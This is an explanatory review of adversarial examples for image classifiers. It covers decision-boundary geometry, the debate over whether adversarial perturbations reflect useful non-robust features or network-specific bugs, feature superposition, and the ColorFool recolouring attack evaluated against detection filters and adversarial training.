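The singular values fell quickly for CaffeNet's normals but slowly for random arrows, so most of the normals lie largely within a small set of directions. The researchers took a random mixture of the 100 strongest directions, with a length of 7.8, and added it to photographs not used in the calculation. It changed nearly 38% of the labels, almost four times as many as random noise. The universal perturbation changes even more because the algorithm chooses the best mixture.

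DeepFool's perturbations are not always normal to the decision boundary. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, they ran nearly parallel to it, as the section on SuperDeepFool described. Nobody has reported the same check for CaffeNet, so its singular values may partly reflect how DeepFool works rather than the shape of the boundary. The test on new photographs avoids this problem because it measures label changes directly.

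### Flat boundaries and crowded space

The estimate for random noise assumes that boundaries are nearly flat. According to Mickisch and colleagues, Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature and found that, near natural images, the boundary is flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. This fits DeepFool's success with flat approximations and explains how a boundary can be very close but hard to hit by accident. In another experiment that Mickisch and colleagues describe, random perturbations rarely changed the labels of clean images but often changed those of images made with the fast gradient sign method, so the wrong labels this attack produces evidently tend to be unstable.

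Decision boundaries also differ in total area. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimates this area by sampling points and counting how many lie within a short distance ε of a boundary. These points fill a thin layer on both sides of the boundary, and the layer's volume is roughly 2ε times the area. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with smaller boundaries were more accurate on new images. The relation was less stable for fully connected networks. The method finds nearby boundaries with the fast gradient sign method, so it can miss some, particularly where gradients have almost vanished.

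Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of the regions inside the boundaries. They collected many samples by starting from random noise and following the gradient until a network was more than 90% confident of a class, then estimated the number of dimensions in which the samples varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for natural images of one class. If each class's region extends in almost every direction, every image is near all of them. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, and images lay farther from their regions.

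This describes closeness more than it explains it. Each sample starts as noise and moves only until the network is confident. If confident regions are close to everything, the samples will barely move and will vary almost as much as the noise did. A simplified model by Salvatore and colleagues, in which each region is an ellipsoid, also gives distances that are too large. Extending the ellipsoid to all dimensions reduces the typical squared distance from a random point from about 500 to about 50, but that is still a distance of about 7, whereas attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks succeed at about 0.1.

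Mickisch and colleagues considered two familiar explanations for why the distance from images to the boundary had shrunk during training. Overfitting is a poor explanation, because the test error was still falling at the time. So is a lack of capacity, because adversarial training largely prevented the decline in the same network designs. They also found that misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and that training brought the boundary closer still.

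### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the boundary is close because networks use faint patterns that really do predict the class. Training rewards a network for correct labels, whether or not a person could see the evidence for them.

An invented example shows how a faint pattern can be reliable. Suppose every cat picture in CIFAR-10 contains a fixed pattern that raises or lowers each of its 3,072 values by 0.01, and every dog picture contains the same pattern with its signs reversed. The rest of the picture's content makes each value vary independently by about 0.1, so nobody would notice the pattern. A classifier can multiply each value by the pattern's sign and add up the results. The total averages 30.7 for cats and −30.7 for dogs, and typically varies by 0.1 × √3,072,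 or about 5.5, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But an attacker can shift each value by 0.02 against the pattern, which lowers the average total for cats to −30.7 and makes the classifier label almost all of them as dogs.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

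It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

average of [ minimum over allowed r of y · f(x + r) ] > 0

The faint pattern is useful but non-robust, since its average falls from 30.7 to −30.7.

To test whether real images contain such features, the researchers made a training set in which only non-robust features should point to the right answer:

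1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the original images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as the next class in the list.
3. Use projected gradient descent to perturb the image until the network assigns it to the target class. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation may have an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog might now have the label "cat".
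5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test it on ordinary, unperturbed images with their correct labels.

The second dataset in the table, Restricted ImageNet, groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and insects.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
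| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks trained only on pictures that looked wrongly labelled, yet they classified many normal pictures correctly. Guessing would be right 10% or 11% of the time. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the target class, because quirks of the first network alone would not have helped the new networks classify clean images.

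With random targets, a network might still learn from visible features, because a small perturbation can slightly strengthen a visible feature of the target class. Under the fixed rule, visible features are strongly associated with the wrong label. If every perturbed dog is labelled "frog", a network that learned what dogs look like would call normal dogs frogs and score close to zero on the true labels. An accuracy of 43.7% is therefore strong evidence that the network learned something other than these visible features.

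The same idea could explain transfer. Two networks that learn from similar images will pick up similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features can fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other network designs on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

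They also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each original training image, they altered an unrelated picture until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network gave the same output for both. Ordinary training on the altered pictures produced a network with 85.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 21.9% under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 0%, and the adversarially trained network scored 90.8% and 70.9%. Changing the data alone produced some robustness, but much less than adversarial training did.

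*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment on five collections of medical images and reports that non-robust features are widespread in them. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and finds that non-robust features can also cause mistakes without an attacker.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

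Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not every adversarial example contains a useful feature. He trained a target network and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights. His attack looks for a perturbation that gives the target network the wrong label while the other ten keep the right one:

minimise J(target network, x + r, wrong label) + average of J(other networks, x + r, correct label)

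He then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with these images, shifting every label to the next class. In the table, "Original label" is the share of normal test images that the newly trained network classified correctly. "Next class" is the share that it gave the shifted label, as it would if it had learned from the visible content of the training images.

| Attack | Success on the target network | Success on a new network | Original label | Next class |
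|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His adversarial examples are bugs in one particular network. They fool that network almost every time but do not transfer to others, and a network trained on them learns only their visible content.

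Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its prediction on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Overfitting to wrong labels can therefore bring a boundary close to the images even when the task has no non-robust features.

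In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results and narrowed their original claim. They said they had meant that many, but not all, adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a network's bugs will not be enough. They added that Nakkiran's examples support their account of transfer, since those examples lack useful features and also failed to transfer.

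The reply also states that networks trained on the team's own relabelled images rely more on non-robust features than on visible ones. Nakkiran's ordinary ℓ∞ attack gave the opposite result: 40.4% of test images received the label that fits the visible content, and 23.7% received the correct one. Which features the networks rely on more evidently depends on the attack and the training set-up.

Eric Wallace raised a different objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. The first network chooses the perturbations and thereby the labels, so the second network may just be copying the first, which is called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the second network can have a different design, which rules out a copy of the weights. It can still copy the features the first network uses, but this works only if those features are useful on ordinary images. The reply is convincing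 on that point because the test images were new and unperturbed.

In 2026 researchers tried to measure how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of each attacked network from different starting weights and averaged their outputs. They then calculated

score = change in the average output caused by the attack / typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes

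A score near 1 means the copies react as if the image had really changed class, so the perturbation probably used a shared feature. A score near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network alone.

Bugs were also easy to disrupt with the small crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts that the network had seen in training. When Crawford and colleagues applied these changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for examples made with Nakkiran's method. Of the examples made with Nakkiran's method, 85.7% returned to the label of the original image.

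For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, many successful attacks with very small perturbations were bugs, while larger perturbations mostly used features. Adversarial training protected well against bugs but broke down at about 32/255, where the attack became strong enough to change features. The experiment used projected gradient descent with fixed budgets, whereas minimum-norm attacks stop at the first boundary they can find. If the pattern holds for them too, many of their perturbations may be bugs, and the distances they measure may have little to do with the features in the data.

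### Useful only with labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether a pattern should count as useful if it helps in only one kind of training. They made a "robust" and a "non-robust" version of CIFAR-10 by the layer-matching method that Ilyas and colleagues had used to filter the data. They trained networks on each version in four ways: ordinary training with labels, matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on top of each network and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on the original images.

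In the worst of the four cases, the robust version preserved 79.1% of the original accuracy and the non-robust version only 30.7%. The non-robust version worked well when training used labels. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they shared the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one type of training.

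Ilyas and colleagues had made their claim about training with labels, so the result limits how widely the claim applies but does not contradict it. The test also puts faint patterns at a disadvantage, because most of the visible content in the non-robust pictures comes from an unrelated image. Training without labels does little to make a network pick out a weak signal from that content, whereas labels indicate exactly which signal matters.

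A second finding by Li and colleagues weakens the original argument more than their first. They used AutoAttack to test networks trained in the ordinary way on robust pictures and found little robustness, with 12.4% accuracy in one case at an ℓ∞ size of 4/255. Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, and found that the supposedly robust pictures still contained non-robust features. The claim that non-robust features exist has therefore held up better than the claim that filtering them out of the data makes a network robust.

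Researchers also disagree about how alien these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the features respond to small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but are entangled with patterns people do use. Other features respond to artefacts of the dataset unrelated to anything a person would recognise.

### Features that share neurons

Ilyas and colleagues trace the cause to the data, while a newer account traces it to the way a network stores what it has learned. A layer with n neurons has at most n directions at right angles to one another. Networks often represent more than n features by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Ordinary images activate only a few features at once, so the overlaps cause little trouble, but an attacker can activate many together. If a target feature overlaps with each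 of 100 others by 0.1, raising each of those by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tests the idea in small networks that must compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When each feature was rarer, the networks stored more features and generally became easier to attack as they did. Conversely, adversarial training reduced the number of features stored and roughly halved their average overlap.

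The evidence from a full-sized network is weaker. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a trained ResNet-18, so the paper examines robust and ordinary versions with sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the robust versions more accurately, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. Projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, but the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128, so attacks do not always activate many extra features there.

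Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack for a small linear network. If W is the matrix that turns the input into the hidden layer, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads the current and the target class, the best ℓ2 perturbation is

r proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Attacks found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. The match is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula for the direction is the gradient of the gap between two class scores and holds for any linear network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also notes that the formula does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

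A better test removes the superposition. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the hidden layer as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. They also varied how often the inputs for different classes were active together. With unrelated inputs, each network arranged its features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred, while with strongly related inputs the networks converged on the same arrangement and 98% transferred. A second possible reason that attacks transfer is therefore that similar data can lead networks to overlap their features in similar ways.

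The researchers then narrowed the layer just before the class scores in vision transformers, a common type of image network. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The network with the two-dimensional layer also classified poorly, with 58.7% accuracy on clean images compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional version. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

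Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, can also force features together, as a narrow layer does. As Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay in a transformer without a narrow layer, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable, since an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

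## ColorFool: recolouring parts of an image and passing detection filters

DeepFool and its successors keep the perturbation as small as possible so that people will still recognise what the picture shows. But recognition rarely depends on exact pixel values. A red car repainted blue is still a car, although nearly all its pixel values have changed a great deal. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, therefore dropped the size limit and looked for any altered image that people would label as before but the network would label differently. They relied on shape bias, the finding from psychology that people name new objects mainly by their shape, so a change of colour should not change the label people give.

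### Shifting every hue at once

Hosseini and Poovendran's attack uses the HSV colour space, which describes each pixel by hue, saturation and value. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, running from red at 0 through green and blue back to red at 1. Saturation runs from 0 for grey to 1 for the most vivid form of the colour. Value is the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue numbers.

The attack makes up to N = 1,000 attempts. In attempt i, counting from 0, it draws two random numbers:

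δ_H between 0 and 1, and δ_S between −i/N and i/N

The attack adds the same δ_H to the hue of every pixel and the same δ_S to its saturation, and leaves the value unchanged. The first attempt changes only the hue. Later attempts allow larger changes in saturation, which can make the image look grey or garish. The attack returns the first image that receives a new label. Drawing separate random numbers for each pixel could also fool the network, but it would cover the image with visible noise.

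For example, a pixel with the values (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) is an orange-brown, close to tanned skin. Moving its hue a third of the way round the colour wheel turns it into (0.2, 0.8, 0.4), a bright green. The red value changes by 0.6, about 19 times the limit in the standard ℓ∞ test for CIFAR-10.

Hosseini and Poovendran attacked three CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy after the attack |
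|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Robust network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on original and colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The first hue shift fooled the ordinary network on more than 14% of images, and the rest of the attack's success comes from repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 14% chance, 20 attempts would fool the network on 95% of images. Real attempts succeed less often, because an image the network classifies correctly after one hue shift is more likely to be classified correctly after the next, but the attack can make a thousand attempts. Although it varies only two numbers, it could make the network predict a chosen wrong class in 35.4% of cases.

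The method's weakness is that it shifts all the colours in an image by the same amount, so a shift that turns a curtain a plausible shade of green also turns the person in front of it green.

### Lightness and colour in Lab space

HSV's "value" also differs from the brightness people perceive, so a hue shift can make parts of a picture look lighter or darker. The Lab colour space separates lightness from colour better. Its L coordinate is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a coordinate runs from green at −128 to red at +127, and b from blue at −128 to yellow at +127. Greys have an a and b of zero. Lab is also designed to be perceptually uniform, so equal distances should look like roughly equal differences in colour.

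The orange-brown pixel and the green one both have an HSV value of 0.8, but their lightness in Lab is about 55 and 73, a clearly visible difference. An attack that changes only a and b keeps the pattern of light and dark, which carries most of the information about shape, shading and texture. The lightness can still change slightly, because some combinations of L, a and b do not exist as screen colours and a program has to replace them with colours that do.

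### Which colours ColorFool may change

Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, designed an attack that works in Lab space and treats different parts of the picture differently. Their starting point was that people notice odd colours in some things much more than in others. A wall or a curtain can be almost any colour, but a purple face or a red lawn attracts attention. They chose four sensitive types of region, namely people, vegetation, sky and water, and limited the colours of each:

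| Region | a | b | Permitted colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | unchanged | unchanged | the original ones |
| Vegetation | zero or below | zero or above | greens and yellows |
| Sky | zero or below | zero or below | greens and blues |
| Water | zero or below | zero or below | greens and blues |
| Everything else | any | any | all |

The limits come from earlier work on colouring greyscale photographs, in which people had recommended colours for objects. The attack then proceeds as follows:

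1. A segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 150 types of thing, divides the image into regions.
2. For each region, ColorFool draws one random shift of a and one of b from the permitted range. Every pixel in the region gets the same shift, and L stays as it is.
3. In attempt n of at most N, it multiplies the shifts by n/N, so the first changes are faint and later ones can be strong.
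4. It puts the regions back together, converts the image to ordinary red, green and blue values, and asks the network for a label.
5. If the label has changed, it stops. Otherwise it draws new shifts.

Suppose a lawn's a values range from −40 to −10 and its b values from 20 to 50. To keep every pixel on the green and yellow side, the shift of a must lie between −88 and 10, and the shift of b between −20 and 77. If ColorFool draws −50 and 30 in attempt 100 of 1,000, it applies only a tenth of each, −5 and 3, and the lawn becomes slightly greener and yellower. If the region's original colours were within the green and yellow range, a partial shift keeps them there.

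ColorFool is a black-box attack because it uses no gradients and needs only the label that the network returns, although it may have to submit many versions of the same picture. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, classifies it as "non-traditional" because it does not use a norm to limit how much the image changes.

ColorFool also does not search for the smallest change. The factor n/N favours small changes early on, but the attack accepts the first image that fools the network and does not reduce the change afterwards. Another draw might have succeeded with half the change. Although the draws vary, when Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked 13 ImageNet photographs 500 times each, most runs on a given photograph ended in the same wrong class.

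Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, object that the list of sensitive regions rests on its designers' intuition, which varies from person to person. Animals and food are not on the list, for instance, so ColorFool may turn a dog green or a lemon purple. ColorFool also depends on its segmentation network, so it can give a person any colour if the network labels that person as furniture.

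### Success on the attacked network and on others

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues compared ColorFool with the hue and saturation shift and with four restricted attacks. The restricted attacks were DeepFool; SparseFool, a relative of DeepFool that changes few pixels; the basic iterative method, which repeats small fast gradient sign steps within a budget; and a translation-invariant version of the iterative method, which smooths the gradient to improve transfer. They also ran ColorFool without its colour rules, so every region could take any colour.

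The table gives results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three from each class. In the column headings, the first network is the one the attacker used to make the images, and the second is the one tested.

| Attack | ResNet-50, ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | ResNet-50, AlexNet | AlexNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 7.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| SparseFool | 98.7% | 16.7% | 17.6% | 6.2% |
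| Basic iterative method | 87.3% | 12.3% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| Translation-invariant version | 99.2% | 23.5% | 17.6% | 12.1% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 88.9% | 54.0% | 76.9% | 35.9% |
| ColorFool without colour rules | 94.8% | 36.2% | 60.8% | 10.4% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% | 11.4% |

These rates evidently measure how often a network's label changes, not how often it is wrong, because AlexNet misclassifies 48% of the original photographs but its rate for DeepFool images is only 1.8%.

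All the attacks usually fool the network they were designed against, and they differ mainly in how often their images also fool other networks. Images that ColorFool made against ResNet-50 changed AlexNet's label 59.2% of the time. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that gradient attacks overfit to the weights of one network, while random colours do not. DeepFool's images are also less likely to fool other networks because DeepFool stops just across one network's boundary, and another network's boundary is unlikely to be in exactly the same place.

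Transfer is much weaker in the opposite direction. Images made against AlexNet fooled ResNet-50 only 11.4% of the time, slightly less often than those made by the translation-invariant attack. ColorFool's stopping rule can explain the difference. Faint colour changes are enough to fool AlexNet, so the attack ends early and produces an image still close to the original. Fooling ResNet-50 takes stronger changes, which are often more than enough to fool AlexNet as well.

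The hue shift transfers better than ColorFool between every pair of different networks in the table. The hue shift recolours the whole picture, including the parts that ColorFool protects, and can pick any hue from the first attempt. Its higher transfer therefore comes with less natural colours. The colour rules have little effect on ColorFool's success rates, which differ by at most about three percentage points with and without them.

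Later tests confirm the pattern on newer designs. Yuan and colleagues made ColorFool images against a ResNet-18 and gave them to networks that had not been used in the attack. They counted all errors, so the error rate on the original images is the baseline:

| Tested network | Original images | ColorFool | Hue and saturation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 11.4% | 27.8% | 46.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5% | 22.9% | 37.0% |
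| ViT-S, a vision transformer | 13.3% | 35.5% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, a vision transformer | 5.8% | 9.2% | 22.2% |

ColorFool hardly affected DeiT-S, but ViT-S, which has a similar design, was the most vulnerable of the four networks. Yuan and colleagues' own attack takes its colours from real photographs and refines them with a substitute network's gradients. It raised ResNet-50's error rate to 66.7%, so ColorFool's simple random search probably explains much of its limited transfer.

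### How fragile networks are to any change of colour

A network may misclassify recoloured pictures even when nobody chose the colours to fool it. Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues, in *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*, shifted the hue of ImageNet pictures in steps of 10 degrees around the colour wheel. Averaged over all the shifts, AlexNet lost 41.5% of its original accuracy, ResNet-18 lost 21.4% and ResNet-50 lost 11.3%. Most of the loss occurred within the first 30 degrees. Changing the saturation reduced accuracy much less, by an average of 4% across five networks.

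Plain tints have a similar effect. Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, laid 27 semi-transparent colours over 50,000 ImageNet pictures. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 71.6% to an average of 31.9%, while ResNet-50's fell from 85.8% to 68.5%. Pure green lowered AlexNet's accuracy the most, to 11.6%.

General fragility therefore probably explains much of the transfer to AlexNet. Testing random colours applied at the same strength would show how much the attack adds, but the ColorFool comparison has no row for this. The attack clearly matters for ResNet-50. An average hue shift lowers this network's accuracy by about a ninth, whereas ColorFool changes its label on 91.7% of pictures by trying many colours and keeping one that works.

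Mertens and colleagues found similar sensitivity in copies of the same network design trained on different collections of pictures, and they attribute it to the design. But training seems to matter too, because their remedy, retraining with random hue shifts, made predictions more stable without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures.

*Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) measured the benefit of such training for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. It also tested a design that looks for the same shapes in three hues, and a colour-invariant first layer that discards much of the colour information.

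| ResNet-18 | Accuracy on original images | Average accuracy over hue shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.7% | 54.7% |
| Trained with random colour changes | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Same shapes sought in three hues, early layers only | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Colour-invariant first layer | 65.8% | 64.6% |

Random colour changes during training removed most of the problem with almost no downside. However, these figures are averages, and an attacker looks for the worst colour. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack still considerably lowered the accuracy of their third network, which was also trained on random colour shifts. ColorFool might lower such a network's accuracy more, because it recolours each region separately, while the training shifted the colours of the whole image at once.

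### Detecting adversarial images with filters

A defender can also try to recognise adversarial images and reject them. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, observed that most adversarial perturbations are delicate. Light filtering often destroys them, while an ordinary photograph keeps its label. Their detector therefore classifies each image twice, before and after filtering, and compares the two lists of class probabilities:

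score = ‖probabilities before − probabilities after‖₁

The score is 0 if filtering leaves the network's prediction unchanged and 2 if all the predicted probability shifts from one class to another. If the prediction changes from 80% dog and 20% cat to 10% dog and 90% cat, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The defender can set the alarm threshold without any adversarial images, by scoring a collection of clean images and picking the value that only 5% of their scores exceed. With several filters, the detector uses the highest score.

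Xu and colleagues mainly used re-quantisation, which rounds each colour value to a smaller number of levels, and median filtering, which replaces each value with the median of a small patch around it. They also used a smoothing filter that averages similar patches from different parts of the picture. The best combinations of filters detected 77% of successful DeepFool images on CIFAR-10 and 79% on ImageNet. In these tests, the attackers did not know that the detector existed.

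Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues added a third filter, JPEG compression, and tested the detector on all their attacks. One of their datasets consisted of 3,000 photographs from 60 kinds of private scene, such as nursing rooms and army bases. A privacy competition had selected these scenes as ones that people might not want a computer to recognise. For images made against ResNet-50, the filters together caught the following shares:

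| Attack | Images caught |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 99% |
| Basic iterative method | 95% |
| SparseFool | 89% |
| Translation-invariant version | 81% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 27% |
| ColorFool | 25% |

Even 25% may overstate how well the detector recognises ColorFool images. The researchers used 14 filter settings and set a separate 5% threshold for each. If an alarm from any one setting was enough to flag an image, the combined detector would have flagged more than 5% of clean photographs.

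Filtering the image and accepting the new label worked no better against recolouring. Even with the most effective filter, the recolouring attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on every network and dataset. The same filtering restored the original label for about 70% of DeepFool and SparseFool images.

### Fine patterns and broad ones

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues explain the difference by spatial frequency, or how quickly a pattern changes across an image. Restricted attacks usually produce high-frequency perturbations, which raise one pixel's value and lower the next. ColorFool shifts the colours of a whole region in the same direction, so its perturbation is nearly constant across a wall or the sky and changes abruptly only at the region's edges.

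All three filters remove fine detail and preserve broad areas of colour:

- **Re-quantisation.** With 16 levels, the values 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.533, so a perturbation of 0.01 disappears. A recolouring that raises 0.52 to 0.72 survives, because 0.72 becomes 0.733.
- **Median filtering.** If a single pixel in a patch turns white, the median barely moves. If every pixel in the patch rises by 0.2, so does the median.
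- **JPEG compression.** The format describes each small block of the image as a mixture of smooth and rapidly changing patterns, and it stores the rapid ones least accurately.

The results for the other attacks partly support this account. SparseFool makes large changes to isolated pixels, yet the filters still caught 89% of its images, so a perturbation's size alone does not keep it from being detected. Smoothing the gradient in the iterative attack reduced the share of images caught from 95% to 81%.

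The size and density of a perturbation also affect detection. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the fast gradient sign method's perturbations were fine-grained like DeepFool's but nearly four times as large in ℓ2 norm, and the detector caught only 21% of them. DeepFool's images are also unusually easy to catch because they lie only just across the decision boundary. A fairer test of spatial frequency would compare fine and broad perturbations of equal size that move the image equally far past the boundary.

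ColorFool passed the detection filters even though it never queried the detector during the attack. An attacker who did query it could discard every recolouring it flagged and keep searching.

### Defences built for small perturbations

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested the attacks against adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using three versions of a ResNet-110. The first had ordinary training. The second used the prototype conformity loss, which pulls a network's internal representations of each class together and pushes different classes apart. The third combined this loss with adversarial training on images generated by the basic iterative method.

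| Attack | Ordinary training | Conformity loss | Conformity loss and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 96.9% | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepFool | 85.5% | 78.4% | 66.5% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 86.7% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
| ColorFool | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% |

The defences reduced the success of the restricted attacks but not of ColorFool. The comparison is uneven, because the iterative method had to keep its changes within a set limit and ColorFool had no limit. Adversarial training makes a network resistant to perturbations up to roughly the size it was trained on, and ColorFool's are far larger. The result therefore shows that resistance to small perturbations does not extend to large changes of colour, as Hosseini and Poovendran had already found with Mądry and colleagues' network, but not that adversarial training failed at its own task.

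The same holds for larger networks that the attacker never queried. Yuan and colleagues made ColorFool images against Inception-v3, an ordinary ImageNet network, and tested them on several defences. The table again gives error rates, with undefended networks for comparison.

| Tested network | Original images | ColorFool | Added errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 7.5% | 25.3% | 17.8 |
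| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 29.2% | 57.5% | 28.3 |
| ResNeXt, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 46.3% | 26.5 |
| VGG-19, undefended | 11.4% | 31.8% | 20.4 |
| VGG-19 with JPEG compression | 17.4% | 42.1% | 24.7 |
| VGG-19 with greyscale conversion | 26.7% | 31.1% | 4.4 |

ColorFool added more errors on the two adversarially trained networks than on the undefended ResNet-50. The networks also differ in design, so adversarial training may not be the only cause, but it gave no visible protection. JPEG compression made matters slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues found that compression left the altered colours in place and blurred details of the object, such as an egret's feathers.

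Greyscale conversion was the only one of these defences that removed most of ColorFool's effect, which is expected because the attack leaves lightness nearly unchanged. It was less effective against the hue shift, which raised the error rate to 33.6%. A likely reason is that HSV matches perceived brightness poorly. Greyscale conversion also more than doubled the network's errors on ordinary photographs, but VGG-19 was trained on colour images, and a network trained on greyscale ones would probably lose less accuracy.

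Tests on another recolouring attack suggest that detection remains difficult. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) examines ten defences against AdvColor, an attack on face recognition, and finds that they give limited protection. One defence, a detector, measures where an image's internal representation lies relative to its neighbours. Given one adversarial and one clean image, it would pick out the adversarial one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also proposes a form of adversarial training for colour. Each training step finds the single colour change that causes the most errors across a batch of images and trains the network to withstand it. ColorFool would be a harder test for this method because it gives each region its own colour.

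### Naturalness scored by a program

ColorFool's colour rules are meant to make its images look natural. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues assessed the images with NIMA, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph, rather than by asking people. The table gives NIMA's average scores for images made to fool ResNet-50.

| Images | Private scenes | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
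| Originals | 5.02 | 4.91 | 5.23 |
| DeepFool | 4.95 | 4.88 | 4.93 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 5.05 | 5.01 | 4.80 |
| ColorFool without colour rules | 5.24 | 5.05 | 5.24 |
| ColorFool | 5.22 | 5.04 | 5.24 |

ColorFool's images get NIMA scores at least as high as those of the original photographs, but these scores are hard to interpret as a measure of naturalness. More vivid colours may just make a picture more attractive. The version without colour rules scores just as high, although Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues call its colours unrealistic. The scores are therefore no evidence that protecting skin, sky, plants and water makes the pictures more convincing.

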